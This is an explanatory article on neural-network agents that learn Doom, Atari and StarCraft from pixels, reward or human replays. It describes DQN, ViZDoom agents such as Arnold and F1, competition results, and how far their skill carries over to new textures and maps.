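# Game-playing agents that learn from pixels and from human replays, and how far their skill generalises

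## What does it mean to learn a game from pixels, and to generalise?

A game-playing agent is a program that receives information about a game in progress and chooses the next action. For a long time, programmers wrote these agents by hand, as rules for when to shoot, where to walk and what to build. Since about 2013, researchers have increasingly trained neural networks instead. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable constants, called weights, and training means adjusting the weights to improve the output.

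Two games recur in the early work. Doom (1993) is a first-person shooter in which the player moves through rooms and corridors, seen through the character's eyes, and fights enemies. StarCraft (1998) is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds a base and raises an army to defeat the opponent. Neural networks learned to play Doom from the screen image alone, and to choose what to build in StarCraft by imitating recorded games of skilled players.

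Such a network that scores well on a familiar map may have learned the game or just the map. To find out which, researchers have to change something and test the network again, and the result depends a great deal on what they change.

### One frame of Doom

Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) turned Doom into a research tool in *ViZDoom*. Their software gives a program the image a player would see and accepts button presses in return. Their simplest exercise takes place in a rectangular room. The agent stands at the middle of one long wall, and a stationary monster appears somewhere along the opposite wall. The agent can step left, step right or shoot, and one hit kills the monster.

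The agent bases each decision on one frame, a colour image 60 pixels wide and 45 high. This frame is the observation, which is what the agent receives at one moment. The buttons it presses in response are the action, and three buttons make eight combinations. After each action the game returns a number called the reward. In this room, the agent gains 101 points for killing the monster, loses 5 for a shot that misses, and loses 1 for every action. An agent that takes nine steps sideways and hits with its tenth action ends with 101 − 10 = 91 points. If it also misses one shot along the way, it loses 1 point for the extra action and 5 for the miss, and ends with 85.

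The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, here a neural network. Reinforcement learning means training a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The network learns to line up with a monster before shooting only because doing so brings more reward; no one tells it which shape is a monster or that it should line up.

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the training objective has to include future rewards as well as immediate ones. Lample and Chaplot (2016), in *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a Doom agent for full fights against the game's built-in opponents. They used the standard discounted sum of rewards, $R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{t'-t} r_{t'}$, where $r_{t'}$ is the reward at step $t'$, $T$ is the last step of the game, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which they set to 0.99. A reward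 100 steps away therefore counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Their agent's frame covers 108 degrees of the space around it, so an enemy in the other 252 degrees does not appear in the image. A game's state is its full situation, including the position and health of everything in it, and a game is partially observable when the observation leaves out part of that state. Even flat arcade games have a mild form of this problem, since a single still image of Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction. The usual remedy is to give the agent memory. *Deep Learning for Video Game Playing* (Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues, 2017) describes how a recurrent network takes its own previous internal activity as an extra input alongside the new frame, so that something seen a moment ago can still affect the next action.

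### What "high-dimensional" means

People describing this research nearly always call pixel input "high-dimensional", meaning that each observation contains many numbers. The comparison below counts these numbers for the Doom agents, the Atari agent from *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), and the StarCraft build-order network from *Learning Macromanagement in StarCraft from Replays using Deep Learning* (Justesen and Risi, 2017).

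| System | One observation | Numbers in it |
|---|---|---|
| Lample and Chaplot, Doom | colour frame, 108 × 60 pixels, 3 values each | 19,440 |
| Kempka and colleagues, Doom, one room | colour frame, 60 × 45 pixels, 3 values each | 8,100 |
| Mnih and colleagues, Atari | grey frame, 84 × 84 pixels | 7,056 (28,224 for the four frames that enter together) |
| Justesen and Risi, StarCraft | list of counts and progress values | 210 |

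These inputs are already reduced. Lample and Chaplot shrank a 440 × 225 screen, and they also tried removing the colour, which made the agent faster but worse at the game.

What each number means matters more than how many numbers there are. Each entry in the StarCraft list means the same thing in every game, such as how many units of one type the player owns. A given pixel in Doom can show a wall at one moment and a monster the next. If the agent turns slightly, thousands of the 19,440 values change although the situation is almost the same. A network that takes pixels as input has to identify what is in front of the agent before it can play, whereas the people who designed the StarCraft list did that work in advance. This also affects how the systems can fail. New paint on a wall changes the Doom agent's input but would not affect the StarCraft network, whose input contains no walls.

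### From image to action

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, are the standard tool for learning from pixels. Mnih and colleagues give the size of every layer, so readers can easily follow how their network turns screen images into joystick actions.

The input is the four most recent frames, stacked into 84 × 84 × 4 numbers, because a single frame doesn't show which way the ball is moving. A filter is a small grid of weights, 8 × 8 pixels and four frames deep. The network lays the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the value beneath it, and adds up the products. If the sum is negative, the network replaces it with zero. It then moves the filter four pixels along and repeats. The result is a 20 × 20 map with high values wherever the image resembles the filter's pattern, which might be an edge or a small moving dot.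 The network has 32 such filters, so it produces 32 maps.

Another 64 filters, each 4 × 4, then run over those maps, so they respond to combinations of patterns. They produce 64 maps of 9 × 9, which a last set of 64 filters, each 3 × 3, reduces to 7 × 7. The network has now turned 28,224 pixel values into 3,136 numbers, each of which measures roughly how strongly some feature is present in some region of the screen. A layer of 512 units, each connected to all 3,136 numbers, combines them. A final layer produces one number for each available action, and games have between 4 and 18 actions.

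Because filters are shared, the first layer needs only 32 × 256 = 8,192 weights, whereas a layer of the same size with a separate weight for every connection would need about 361 million. Sharing also provides a limited kind of generalisation. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes convolutional networks as shift-invariant feature recognisers, so a filter that responds to a ball on the left responds to the same ball on the right. But the 512-unit layer has separate weights for every region, so the network may recognise the ball in an unfamiliar place and still choose a bad move. The design also doesn't ensure that a filter will respond to a monster drawn in colours that never occurred in training.

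Each output number, written $Q(s,a)$, is an estimate of future reward: the discounted total that the network predicts if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays as well as possible afterwards. The policy is to take the action with the highest number. To train the estimates, the algorithm compares each one with a target that uses slightly more information, namely the reward that actually followed plus $\gamma$ times the best estimate for the next situation. Suppose the network predicted 9, the game then gave a reward of 1, and the best estimate for the next situation is 10. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, so the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the prediction. Early in training the agent acts entirely at random to find out which actions lead to reward. It gradually comes to rely on its estimates, though a tenth of its actions stay random.

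### Why Atari made the approach prominent

Learning of this kind had a reputation for being unstable when neural networks made the estimates. Successive frames are nearly identical, and each update to the network shifts the targets it is trained to match. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) eased the training with experience replay, a technique already known from L.-J. Lin's 1993 report on robot learning. The agent stores its past experience and trains on random samples from it, rather than on the latest frames in order. (A StarCraft replay, by contrast, is a saved log of a finished game.) In the 2015 work, Mnih and colleagues at Google DeepMind added a separate copy of the network that supplies the targets and changes only at intervals. They called the system a deep Q-network, or DQN.

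DQN played 49 games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, and beat the best earlier learning methods on 43. On a scale where random play is 0% and a professional games tester is 100%, it scored above 75% on 29 games. In *From Pixels to Actions*, DeepMind's account for a general audience, Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) stressed that DQN worked "out of the box" on everything from boxing to car racing. The article in *Nature* spread the method, according to *Back to Basics* (2018), a later paper on Atari agents.

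The comparison with people needs some care, because the tester had about two hours of practice on each game while DQN had about 38 days' worth of play. Atari also suits the method. Plaat points out that most of these are reflex games, where the consequences of an action show up quickly, so matching a screen to a joystick move is much like matching a photograph to a label. Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long plans, remained a major challenge for DQN and every other agent of the time.

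### Reward or recordings

An agent can learn from reward or from recordings of people playing. Training a policy to predict what those people did is called imitation learning. Justesen and Risi's StarCraft network outputs a probability for each of 58 things the player could produce next, and training raises the probability of the one the human chose. The penalty for each example is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is about 0.5 if the network gave the human's choice 60% and 2.3 if it gave it 10%.

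Learning from human replays is appealing because it is fast. The recorded players already know how to play, and their games contain long, purposeful sequences that an agent pressing buttons at random might take a very long time to find. But Justesen and Risi point out that a network trained this way learns the most probable action, which may not be the best one. Players also choose differently in identical situations and sometimes make mistakes, and the network learns from all of these choices. Justesen, Bontrager and colleagues add that recordings may lack situations the agent will later have to handle, and that an agent that only imitates cannot discover a strategy absent from the data.

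Learning from reward can also limit generalisation. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, that optimising against a game can fit the agent closely to the training game's particular rewards and behaviour. So an agent trained by imitation is less reliable in situations that no human in the data reached. A reward-trained agent is less reliable in situations it never met in training, or when something that happened to coincide with reward in training no longer does.

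The choice of teacher (reward or recordings) is independent of the choice of input (pixels or counts). The early Doom agents combined pixels with reward, and the StarCraft network combined counts with recordings, but pixels can also be combined with human demonstrations. ViZDoom has a mode in which the program watches a human play, and later systems learned Minecraft by imitation from video.

### Measuring the loss

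A level is one concrete map or layout of a game, with the rules and controls unchanged. The usual measure of how far skill carries over to new levels is the generalisation gap. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training levels}) - R(\pi, \text{test levels})$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $R$ its average score (their notation is more general). Take an invented agent that averages 80 points on the 200 levels it trained on and 55 on unseen levels from the same source. Its gap is 80 − 55 = 25 points.

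An agent can have a small gap and still play badly. One that presses buttons at random and scores 3 points on every level has a gap of zero. The gap also misleads if the unseen levels are easier than the training levels, or if the two sets award points differently. Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend the score on unseen levels as the main result, with the gap as a supplement, useful mainly to someone who needs assurance that performance won't fall much after training.

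For a long time, researchers rarely asked whether agents could generalise, because they tested agents in the same environment they had trained them in. For the 2015 Atari scores, Mnih and colleagues varied the starting conditions between test runs, but they tested each network on the same game it had been trained on for 50 million frames.

### What can change

A claim that an agent can handle "unseen" conditions is vague unless it specifies what was unseen. To a human eye, the mildest change is a new appearance, such as different wall textures or colours in the same rooms. A new layout moves the walls, items and enemies, but everything still looks and works as before. A new goal changes what earns reward, and a new rule changes what actions do, for instance by making a weapon's shots travel slowly. A new opponent responds differently to the same play, while the map and rules stay the same.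 A new game may change all of these at once, along with what the buttons do.

Kirk and colleagues sort test environments in a similar way, though they leave opponents aside. Of the 55 environments in their survey, 42 vary the starting situation (which includes layout), 29 the appearance, 20 the reward, and 19 the rules by which the game evolves. Rearranging or repainting objects is easier to program than a game with adjustable rules. As of 2021, researchers had fewer ways to test new goals and rules than new maps. To test a new goal, researchers also usually need to give the agent some indication of what the goal is. Otherwise, failure may not reflect a lack of skill.

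It also matters how much the test levels differ from the training levels. If training included rooms with two to six monsters, a room with four is new only in its details, while a room with twelve is outside the range the agent has practised. Kirk and colleagues call the first case interpolation and the second extrapolation. In between are new combinations of familiar things, such as a wall colour and a monster type that both appeared in training but never together.

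### What the agent may reuse

A zero-shot test puts the trained agent in a new situation without further training there. Fine-tuning first trains the agent further on the new task. An agent can fail the zero-shot test badly and still learn the new task quickly with fine-tuning, so reporting only that it "transferred" is ambiguous. Kirk and colleagues allow a policy with memory to adapt within a single episode of a zero-shot test, as long as it gets no practice episodes beforehand.

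DQN illustrates another ambiguity in the word "general". Its designers used the same network layout, learning algorithm and settings on all 49 games. They had chosen the settings through informal trials on five games, so the method also worked on 44 games for which nobody had tuned it. But they trained a separate network from scratch on each game. The experiment therefore showed that the learning procedure generalised across games, but it did not test whether skill learned in one game would transfer to another.

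Luo and colleagues use this distinction to sort the later systems. DreamerV3, a more recent learning algorithm, handles more than 150 tasks with one configuration but learns a separate policy for each. Gato uses a single network with the same weights for Atari games, robot control and text. Sharing weights across practised games is still a weaker form of generalisation than playing an unpractised one. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer learned 41 Atari games in one network, but was tested on five held-out games only after fine-tuning on them. Luo and colleagues caution that even zero-shot success on a whole unseen game may come from skills that many games share, such as navigating or using objects, rather than from working out unfamiliar rules.

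## How did neural networks learn to play Doom from the screen?

By 2015, DQN had beaten a professional tester at many Atari games, and researchers wanted a harder test. Atari's worlds are flat, and the player looks at them from outside. Kempka and colleagues wanted a game with a first-person view, like that of a robot's camera, and compared seven shooters before choosing Doom. Its source code is open, it works at very low resolutions, and it can draw its images without a graphics card. As a result, their platform, ViZDoom, can produce nearly 7,000 small frames a second on one processor core, whereas a person plays at 35. It can also pause the game until the agent picks an action. Researchers can build their own maps, rules and rewards with level editors that Doom's fans had already written.

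### Why Doom is harder than Atari

A Doom frame shows only what is in the agent's field of view, and Hafner (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, lists other information it leaves out. Walls hide whatever is behind them, and the flat image doesn't give distances directly. It also can't show whether an enemy the agent passed in another room is still there. An Atari agent can usually play well from the last few frames, but a Doom agent may need to remember things for much longer, and it has to find its way around a building before it can score.

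Rewards also come late. To get a kill, the agent must explore until it meets an enemy, aim, and fire a rocket that takes time to arrive. Lample and Chaplot point out that an agent rewarded only for kills rarely receives a reward. When it does, it has no direct way to tell which of its earlier actions earned it.

Kempka and colleagues ran into these problems in their second exercise, a maze whose acid floor drains the agent's health. To survive, the agent has to pick up medical kits and avoid vials of poison. It scores one point for every tick of the game's clock that it survives, up to 2,100 in a minute, and an agent that stands still scores 284. After 29 hours of training and testing, their agent averaged about 1,300. It had learned to head for the kits and back out of dead ends. But it often hesitated, turning left and right on the spot, and from some starting positions it lasted no longer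 than a player acting at random.

They also found that an agent can score lower if it chooses actions too often. In the room with a single monster, an agent that chose a new action on every frame averaged 51.5 points, while one that repeated each action over the next four frames averaged 82.2. Both made 600,000 choices in training, but the second agent played about 105,000 rounds and the first about 7,000. Repeating each action over 40 frames lowered the average to 56.2, because the agent could no longer aim finely. The three systems described below all repeat their actions for a few frames.

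Standard algorithms struggled once there were many enemies. Hafner trained DQN and A3C (a newer method, explained below) in a hall with four side rooms, where monsters kept appearing. Both agents learned sensible behaviour, but neither scored highly in the training time he gave them.

### The Q-learning loss

Arnold, the agent that Lample and Chaplot built, learns to estimate $Q(s,a)$ as DQN does. Written out for an agent that follows policy $\pi$ after taking action $a$, this Q-value is the expected discounted reward:

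$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\right]$$

The best possible policy has the highest Q-values, written $Q^*$, and these satisfy a consistency rule called the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward and $s'$ is the next situation. The right-hand side has the same form as DQN's training target. Q-learning trains the network to satisfy this rule by minimising the average squared difference between the two sides:

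$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(y - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right], \qquad y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a')$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. In the earlier example, with a prediction of 9 and a target of 10.9, the loss is $1.9^2 = 3.61$. Each update treats the target $y$ as fixed.

As Hafner explains, an update of this kind directly changes only the value of the situation just before a reward. If a rocket hits 20 steps after the agent fires it, the network first has to learn that the last moment before the hit is valuable, then the moment before that, and so on back to the shot. This can take many updates, so giving a Doom agent earlier feedback helps.

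### Arnold

Lample and Chaplot began with a recurrent version of DQN. An ordinary DQN estimates $Q(s,a)$, but a Doom agent never has the full state $s$. The recurrent version estimates $Q(o_t, h_{t-1}, a)$, where $o_t$ is the current frame and $h_{t-1}$ is the network's memory from the previous step.

This worked in simple scenarios but failed in a deathmatch, where every player tries to kill the others. The agents fired constantly, relying on enemies to walk into the line of fire. A small penalty for using ammunition made no difference, and a large one stopped them from firing at all. Lample and Chaplot concluded that the agents couldn't reliably detect when an enemy was in view.

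To address this, they used information that the game already has, changing its engine to report whether an enemy was visible in each training frame. They then gave the network a second output, branching off after the convolutional layers, to predict this yes-or-no label. Training minimised the Q-learning loss and the labelling error together. Because both outputs depend on the same convolutional filters, the filters had to learn to detect enemies, and the part of the network that chooses actions could use what they detected. Within a few hours, the network detected enemies with about 90% accuracy.

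The engine provides these labels only in training, so Arnold has to detect enemies from the screen image when it plays. After 65 hours of training, the best kill-to-death ratio was under 2.0 without the labels and over 4.0 with them. Sharing the filters seems to have been essential. When Lample and Chaplot trained a separate network to detect enemies and passed its predictions to the memory, the agent did no better than the original one.

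Arnold has a second network for moving around the map. At each step, this navigation network chooses the action if the fighting network detects no enemies or the agent has run out of ammunition. The navigation network is a plain DQN without memory, and its only actions are moving forward, turning left and turning right. Lample and Chaplot added it partly because their single-network agents tended to stay in one place and wait for someone to come past.

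Both networks learn from shaped rewards, which are small extra rewards for things that usually lead to success. The fighting network is rewarded for kills and penalised for suicides, but it also gains points for picking up items and loses points when its health drops or it fires. The navigation network trains on a map without enemies, where it gains points for collecting items and for distance travelled, and loses points for walking on lava.

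On one map that Arnold had trained on, adding the navigation network raised the number of items Arnold collected in 15 minutes from 14 to 46. Deaths fell from 36 to 25, and the kill-to-death ratio rose from 4.64 to 5.52. Kills also fell, from 167 to 138, so the better ratio came entirely from fewer deaths. The map was small and crowded, so an agent that waited in one spot still met plenty of enemies.

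### Direct future prediction

Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, replaced the single reward with several constantly changing quantities. Their agent receives the current frame in greyscale and three measurements that a human player also sees on the screen: ammunition, health and frags (here, the number of monsters killed). For each possible action, the network predicts how these measurements will change after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, the last of which is about 3.7 seconds ahead.

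Let $\mathbf{m}_t$ be the list of measurements at time $t$, and let $\tau_k$ be the $k$-th of the six time offsets. The change in the measurements over that offset is

$$\Delta_k = \mathbf{m}_{t+\tau_k} - \mathbf{m}_t$$

The network has to predict all six changes, which together form one list, $\mathbf{f}$. A second list, $\mathbf{g}$, holds the goal, expressed as a weight for each of these changes. The network $F$ makes a prediction for every action $a$ from the current observation $\mathbf{o}_t$ and the goal, and the agent takes the action whose prediction has the highest weighted sum:

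$$a_t = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbf{g}^{\top} F(\mathbf{o}_t, a, \mathbf{g}; \theta)$$

In an invented example, the agent has two possible actions and uses only the prediction for 32 steps ahead. The system first divides ammunition by 7.5 and health by 30 to put the measurements on a similar scale. The network predicts that shooting now will leave the agent with 15 fewer rounds, 30 less health and 2 more kills. It predicts that turning towards a medical kit will leave the agent with the same ammunition as now, 30 more health and, on average, 0.8 more kills. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's standard weights are 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills.

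| Action | Predicted change $\mathbf{f}$ (ammunition, health, frags) | $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{f}$ with weights (0.5, 0.5, 1) | $\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{f}$ with weights (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | (−2, −1, 2) | −1 − 0.5 + 2 = 0.5 | 2 |
| Turn to the medical kit | (0, 1, 0.8) | 0 + 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.8 |

With the standard goal weights, the agent goes for the medical kit. If only kills count, it shoots, although the network's parameters haven't changed. The real agent adds up the weighted sums for 8, 16 and 32 steps ahead, counting the 32-step sum twice.

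Training is simpler than in Q-learning. The agent plays, records what happened to its measurements, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error of its predictions:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{i} \left\| F(\mathbf{o}_i, a_i, \mathbf{g}_i; \theta) - \mathbf{f}_i \right\|^2$$

The target $\mathbf{f}_i$ is what actually happened, whereas the target in Q-learning contains the network's own estimate of the future. The measurements also change far more often than the agent makes a kill, so the network almost always has something to learn from. But the goal has to be something the measurements can express, and the agent can't plan more than a few seconds ahead. It also acts on the current frame alone, with no memory of earlier ones.

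The agent has eight buttons and can press them in any combination, which gives 256 possible actions. Most of these have nearly the same consequences over the next few seconds. Dosovitskiy and Koltun therefore split the network's output into two parts. One predicts the average outcome over all actions, and the other predicts how each action differs from that average. Without this split, the score in one test fell from 22.6 frags to 16.5.

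Direct future prediction was compared with DQN and A3C in four scenarios. In the easiest, collecting medical kits in a square room, A3C and direct future prediction finished with almost the same health, 97.5 and 97.7. In the Battle scenario, where monsters attack the agent in a maze, direct future prediction averaged 33.5 frags (kills) per one-minute episode, A3C 5.6 and DQN 1.2. In a more complicated maze, the scores were 16.5, 6.7 and 0.4. All three methods trained for 50 million steps and pursued the same weighted mix of ammunition, health and frags, so A3C and DQN weren't learning from kills alone.

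In a version of the Battle maze with varied wall textures, Dosovitskiy and Koltun removed parts of the method to find out where the advantage came from.

| What the network predicts | Frags |
|---|---|
| All three measurements, six offsets | 22.6 |
| All three measurements, longest offset only | 17.2 |
| Frags only, six offsets | 10.3 |
| Frags only, longest offset only | 5.0 |

Predicting additional measurements more than quadrupled the number of kills, even though the test counted only kills. Dosovitskiy and Koltun take this as evidence that an agent learns better from a rich stream of measurements than from a single reward. The table probably overstates that effect, because an agent that predicts only kills also can't take its health or ammunition into account when choosing an action. It may get fewer kills partly because it runs out of bullets or dies early, not only because it learns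 less about the game.

### F1

Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, kept the single reward and made the early stages of training easier. Their agent, F1, uses A3C, short for asynchronous advantage actor-critic. In this method, a network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each action, $\pi(a \mid s)$, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, $V(s)$. The training rule for the actor is

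$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left(R_t - V(s_t)\right) \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t) + \beta \nabla_\theta H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the size of the adjustments. Suppose the critic expected a reward of 2 and the agent then collected 5. The difference is +3, so the rule makes the action it took more likely. If the agent had collected only 1, the difference would be −1 and the action would become less likely. The last term contains the entropy $H$, which is high when the probabilities are spread out, and it keeps the agent trying different actions. Without enough variety, Wu and Tian note, the actor and critic can reinforce each other's mistakes in a small part of the game and never find out about the rest. They ran 255 copies of Doom at once, so that each training batch mixed experience from many different situations.

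F1 receives the last four frames, an enlarged copy of the centre of each to help it aim, and its own health and ammunition. Like Arnold, it has shaped rewards. It gains 1 point for a kill and 0.15 for picking up ammunition. It loses 1 point for a death, 0.05 for each unit of health lost, 0.04 for each unit of ammunition used, and a small amount for every action during which it hardly moves. But it uses no labels that show where the enemies are, which Wu and Tian present as an advantage for games whose code researchers cannot modify.

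Plain A3C did not learn to play acceptably on the competition map, so Wu and Tian used a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of increasing difficulty. Training began on a simple square map with four pillars. In the first of eight stages, the enemies moved at 20% of their normal speed, had 40 units of health and carried only pistols. In the last, they moved at full speed, had 100 units of health and carried rocket launchers. During training, the program shifted the mix of stages towards harder ones when the agent scored more than 10 frags and towards easier ones when it did not. Training then continued on the competition map. F1's success suggests that A3C's score of 5.6 frags in the Battle scenario was due at least as much to the lack of such preparation as to a limit of the algorithm, though the maps and enemies differed.

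The trained network used movement in its input. It averaged 10.34 frags with the normal four frames, 8.50 with four copies of the current frame, and 2.39 when Wu and Tian reversed the four frames so that everything seemed to move backwards.

### The known-map competitions

*ViZDoom Competitions* (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018) describes two competitions that the makers of ViZDoom held in 2016 and 2017, in which agents from different teams fought each other. During matches, the agents received only the screen that a human player sees, including the health and ammunition displays. One track used a map that the teams had in advance, and the only weapon was a rocket launcher. The other used unknown maps, and an agent based on direct future prediction won it in 2016.

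Frags in these competitions are kills minus suicides. The table lists the leading agents on the known map, F1's result when the organisers re-entered it in 2017, and the hand-programmed behaviour.

| Year and place | Agent | Frags | Deaths | Suicides | Hand-coded behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 1st | F1 | 559 | 413 | 38 | faster moving and turning; getting unstuck |
| 2016, 2nd | Arnold | 413 | 217 | 119 | constant crouching |
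| 2016, 3rd | Clyde | 393 | 509 | 83 | none reported |
| 2016, 4th | TUHO | 312 | 465 | 112 | turn and fire when a detector finds an enemy |
| 2017, 1st | Marvin | 248 | 213 | 67 | an aiming rule that takes over when the network is unsure |
| 2017, 2nd | Arnold2 | 245 | 291 | 69 | run straight after about a second without moving |
| 2017, 3rd | Axon | 215 | 278 | 37 | none reported |
| 2017, 5th | F1 | 164 | 290 | 15 | as in 2016 |

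The totals for the two years aren't comparable, because the 2017 competition had fewer matches and made agents wait ten seconds after each death. But F1, the previous champion, also played in 2017, and that year's winner scored about 50% more than it did. Two of the top three agents in 2017, Marvin and Axon, had learned first from recordings of people playing and then from reward.

Programmers wrote some of these agents' behaviour by hand. The clearest example is Arnold's crouching in 2016. No agent that year could aim up or down, so many shots missed an opponent who stayed low. Arnold's programmers made it hold down the crouch key, which accounts for much of its low number of deaths. The organisers banned crouching in 2017, and Arnold2 still finished only three frags behind the winner, so Arnold's skill did not depend on the trick. Other teams wrote much more by hand. YanShi, which came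 sixth on the known map in 2017, combined a trained enemy detector with a mapping algorithm, a search algorithm and rules for dodging and for getting out of corners. Such rules mostly fixed things that the networks had failed to learn, like moving on from a dead end.

### Were the agents better than people?

Lample and Chaplot reported that Arnold outperformed human players, but Wydmuch and colleagues concluded that every agent in the competitions was weaker than humans. Both findings can be true because they come from different tests.

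Lample and Chaplot had 20 people play with rocket launchers on the small map where Arnold had trained. In the first test, people and agent played separately against ten of the game's built-in opponents for three minutes. Arnold averaged 27.6 kills and 5.0 deaths, and the people averaged 12.6 kills and 8.3 deaths. In the second test, people played against Arnold for five minutes. Arnold killed them 8.0 times per game, and they killed it 5.5 times. The gap looks wider in the kill-to-death ratios, 1.33 for Arnold and 0.49 for the people, because these count suicides as deaths. People killed themselves 3.2 times per game, mostly by firing rockets too close to a wall or an enemy, and Arnold killed itself 0.5 times. Fast, accurate aiming in tight spaces decides such games, and the fighting network had practised it for days.

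The organisers, who had watched hours of matches and knew the agents' habits, judged the 2016 agents decent at aiming and shooting but poor at defence, escape and exploration. The agents did not try to dodge rockets or chase enemies that left their view. The 2017 agents were stronger, but one of the organisers could still beat them all consistently and by a considerable margin, though it took effort and concentration. The organisers give no scores for these games, and one expert is a small sample, but their match statistics also suggest that the agents played worse than people. The organisers estimated that people have an opponent in view for close to 100% of the shots they fire. On the known map in 2017, the best agent reached 64% and the worst 35%.

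Arnold was therefore better than an average player in a short game on a map it had learned, but worse than a practised player who knew how to exploit its weaknesses. The first result is weak evidence of skill at Doom as a whole. Wydmuch and colleagues point out that even a deathmatch is easier than finishing the original single-player levels, where the player has to find keys and switches to open the way forward. For the 2018 competition, they replaced the known-map track with randomly generated single-player levels.

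### Faster training and self-play

Later work on Doom agents relied more on scale. *Sample Factory* (Petrenko, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a training system that processes up to 130,000 frames a second on a single machine with one graphics card. That is about an hour of play at Doom's normal speed every second. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's system needed about 17 hours for 50 million steps of four frames each, which would take about 26 minutes at Sample Factory's top speed.

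Most of the gain comes from keeping every part of the machine busy. Training involves three jobs: running the game, choosing actions with the network, and updating the network. In simpler systems, the game stops while the network picks an action, and everything stops while the network learns. Sample Factory gives each job to separate processes that work at the same time. Each process that runs the game also holds two groups of games, so it can advance one group while the network chooses actions for the other. The drawback is that some of the experience comes from a slightly older version of the policy than the one being updated. Petrenko and colleagues correct for the difference mathematically and limit how far a single update can change the policy.

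They used this speed to train agents for Doom's full multiplayer game through self-play, in which agents practise against copies of themselves or other agents in training. The opponents improve along with the agent, so researchers don't have to design a series of harder enemies the way Wu and Tian did. Training a population of agents together also gives each one a wider range of opponents, which can stop it from settling on a style that works against only one rival. Petrenko and colleagues describe the resulting agents as highly capable. These agents learned only one game, but researchers have since also used Doom to test agents trained on many games.

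## What did the Doom agents carry over to new maps, textures and goals?

Arnold's games against people and the known-map matches all took place on maps that the agents could practise on. Several of the same researchers also tested their agents in places the agents had never seen. Dosovitskiy and Koltun's test is the most informative, because they also trained an agent for each new setting. Without this comparison, a low score in a new maze could just mean that the maze is hard.

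### Repainting the maze

Dosovitskiy and Koltun used texture randomisation, which changes the images on walls and other surfaces during training. They made 100 randomly textured versions of the simple maze from the Battle scenario and the more complex one. They used 90 versions for training and 10 for testing, and no texture appeared in both groups.

"Learning to Act by Predicting the Future" trained five agents with direct future prediction and tested each in four settings without further training. The table gives the average number of monsters killed per episode.

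| Trained in | Simple maze, original textures | Simple maze, unseen textures | Complex maze, original textures | Complex maze, unseen textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple maze, original textures | 33.6 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Simple maze, varied textures | 29.8 | 22.6 | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Complex maze, original textures | 17.8 | 8.1 | 17.1 | 5.1 |
| Complex maze, varied textures | 20.9 | 15.6 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
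| Complex maze, varied textures, larger network | 22.0 | 19.4 | 12.4 | 12.7 |

The agent trained in the simple maze with its original textures kills 33.6 monsters there, but only 3.9 when the textures change and the layout stays the same, a drop of 88%. That is below the 5.6 that A3C, the weaker method in the earlier comparison, averaged after training in this maze.

Training on varied textures prevents most of this drop. The second agent in the table, which was trained this way, kills 22.6 monsters in versions of the simple maze with textures it has never seen, almost six times as many as the first agent. It does slightly worse in the original maze, where it kills 29.8 monsters and the first agent kills 33.6.

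It isn't clear how much of the remaining difference between 22.6 and 33.6 comes from unfamiliarity, because random textures may make monsters harder to pick out even for an agent trained on them. A score on the 90 training versions would help separate the two causes and is needed to calculate a generalisation gap in the strict sense, but the table doesn't include one. The same random procedure produced all 100 versions, so the ten test versions contain new textures of a familiar kind. The experiment doesn't cover other visual changes, such as sudden darkness or fog in the maze.

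### Moving to the other maze

Training with varied textures helped much less when the layout was new. An agent trained in the simple maze with varied textures killed 5.4 monsters in the complex maze, compared with 1.6 for an agent trained only on the simple maze's original textures and 17.1 for an agent trained in the complex maze itself.

The score of 17.1 is a demanding standard, because that agent had trained in the same maze with the same textures. The agent trained in the complex maze with varied textures scored 10.8 in the same test, twice the 5.4 scored by the agent new to the maze. When the textures were also unseen, the agent new to the maze scored 6.2 and the one that knew the layout scored 10.2. Part of the skill therefore carried over, presumably recognising monsters and aiming at them, but practice in the right maze still made a large difference.

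Agents lost less when they moved from the complex maze to the simple one. The agent trained in the complex maze with its original textures scored 17.1 there and 17.8 in the simple maze, a generalisation gap of 17.1 − 17.8 = −0.7. This gap understates the loss because the simple maze is easier. An agent trained in the simple maze scores 33.6 there, so the transferred agent reached only about half that score.

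The agent trained in the complex maze also seems to have learned more about textures. Dosovitskiy and Koltun describe that maze as having multiple textures, and the agent trained there scored 8.1 in the repainted simple maze, about twice as much as the agent that had learned the simple maze's layout with its original textures.

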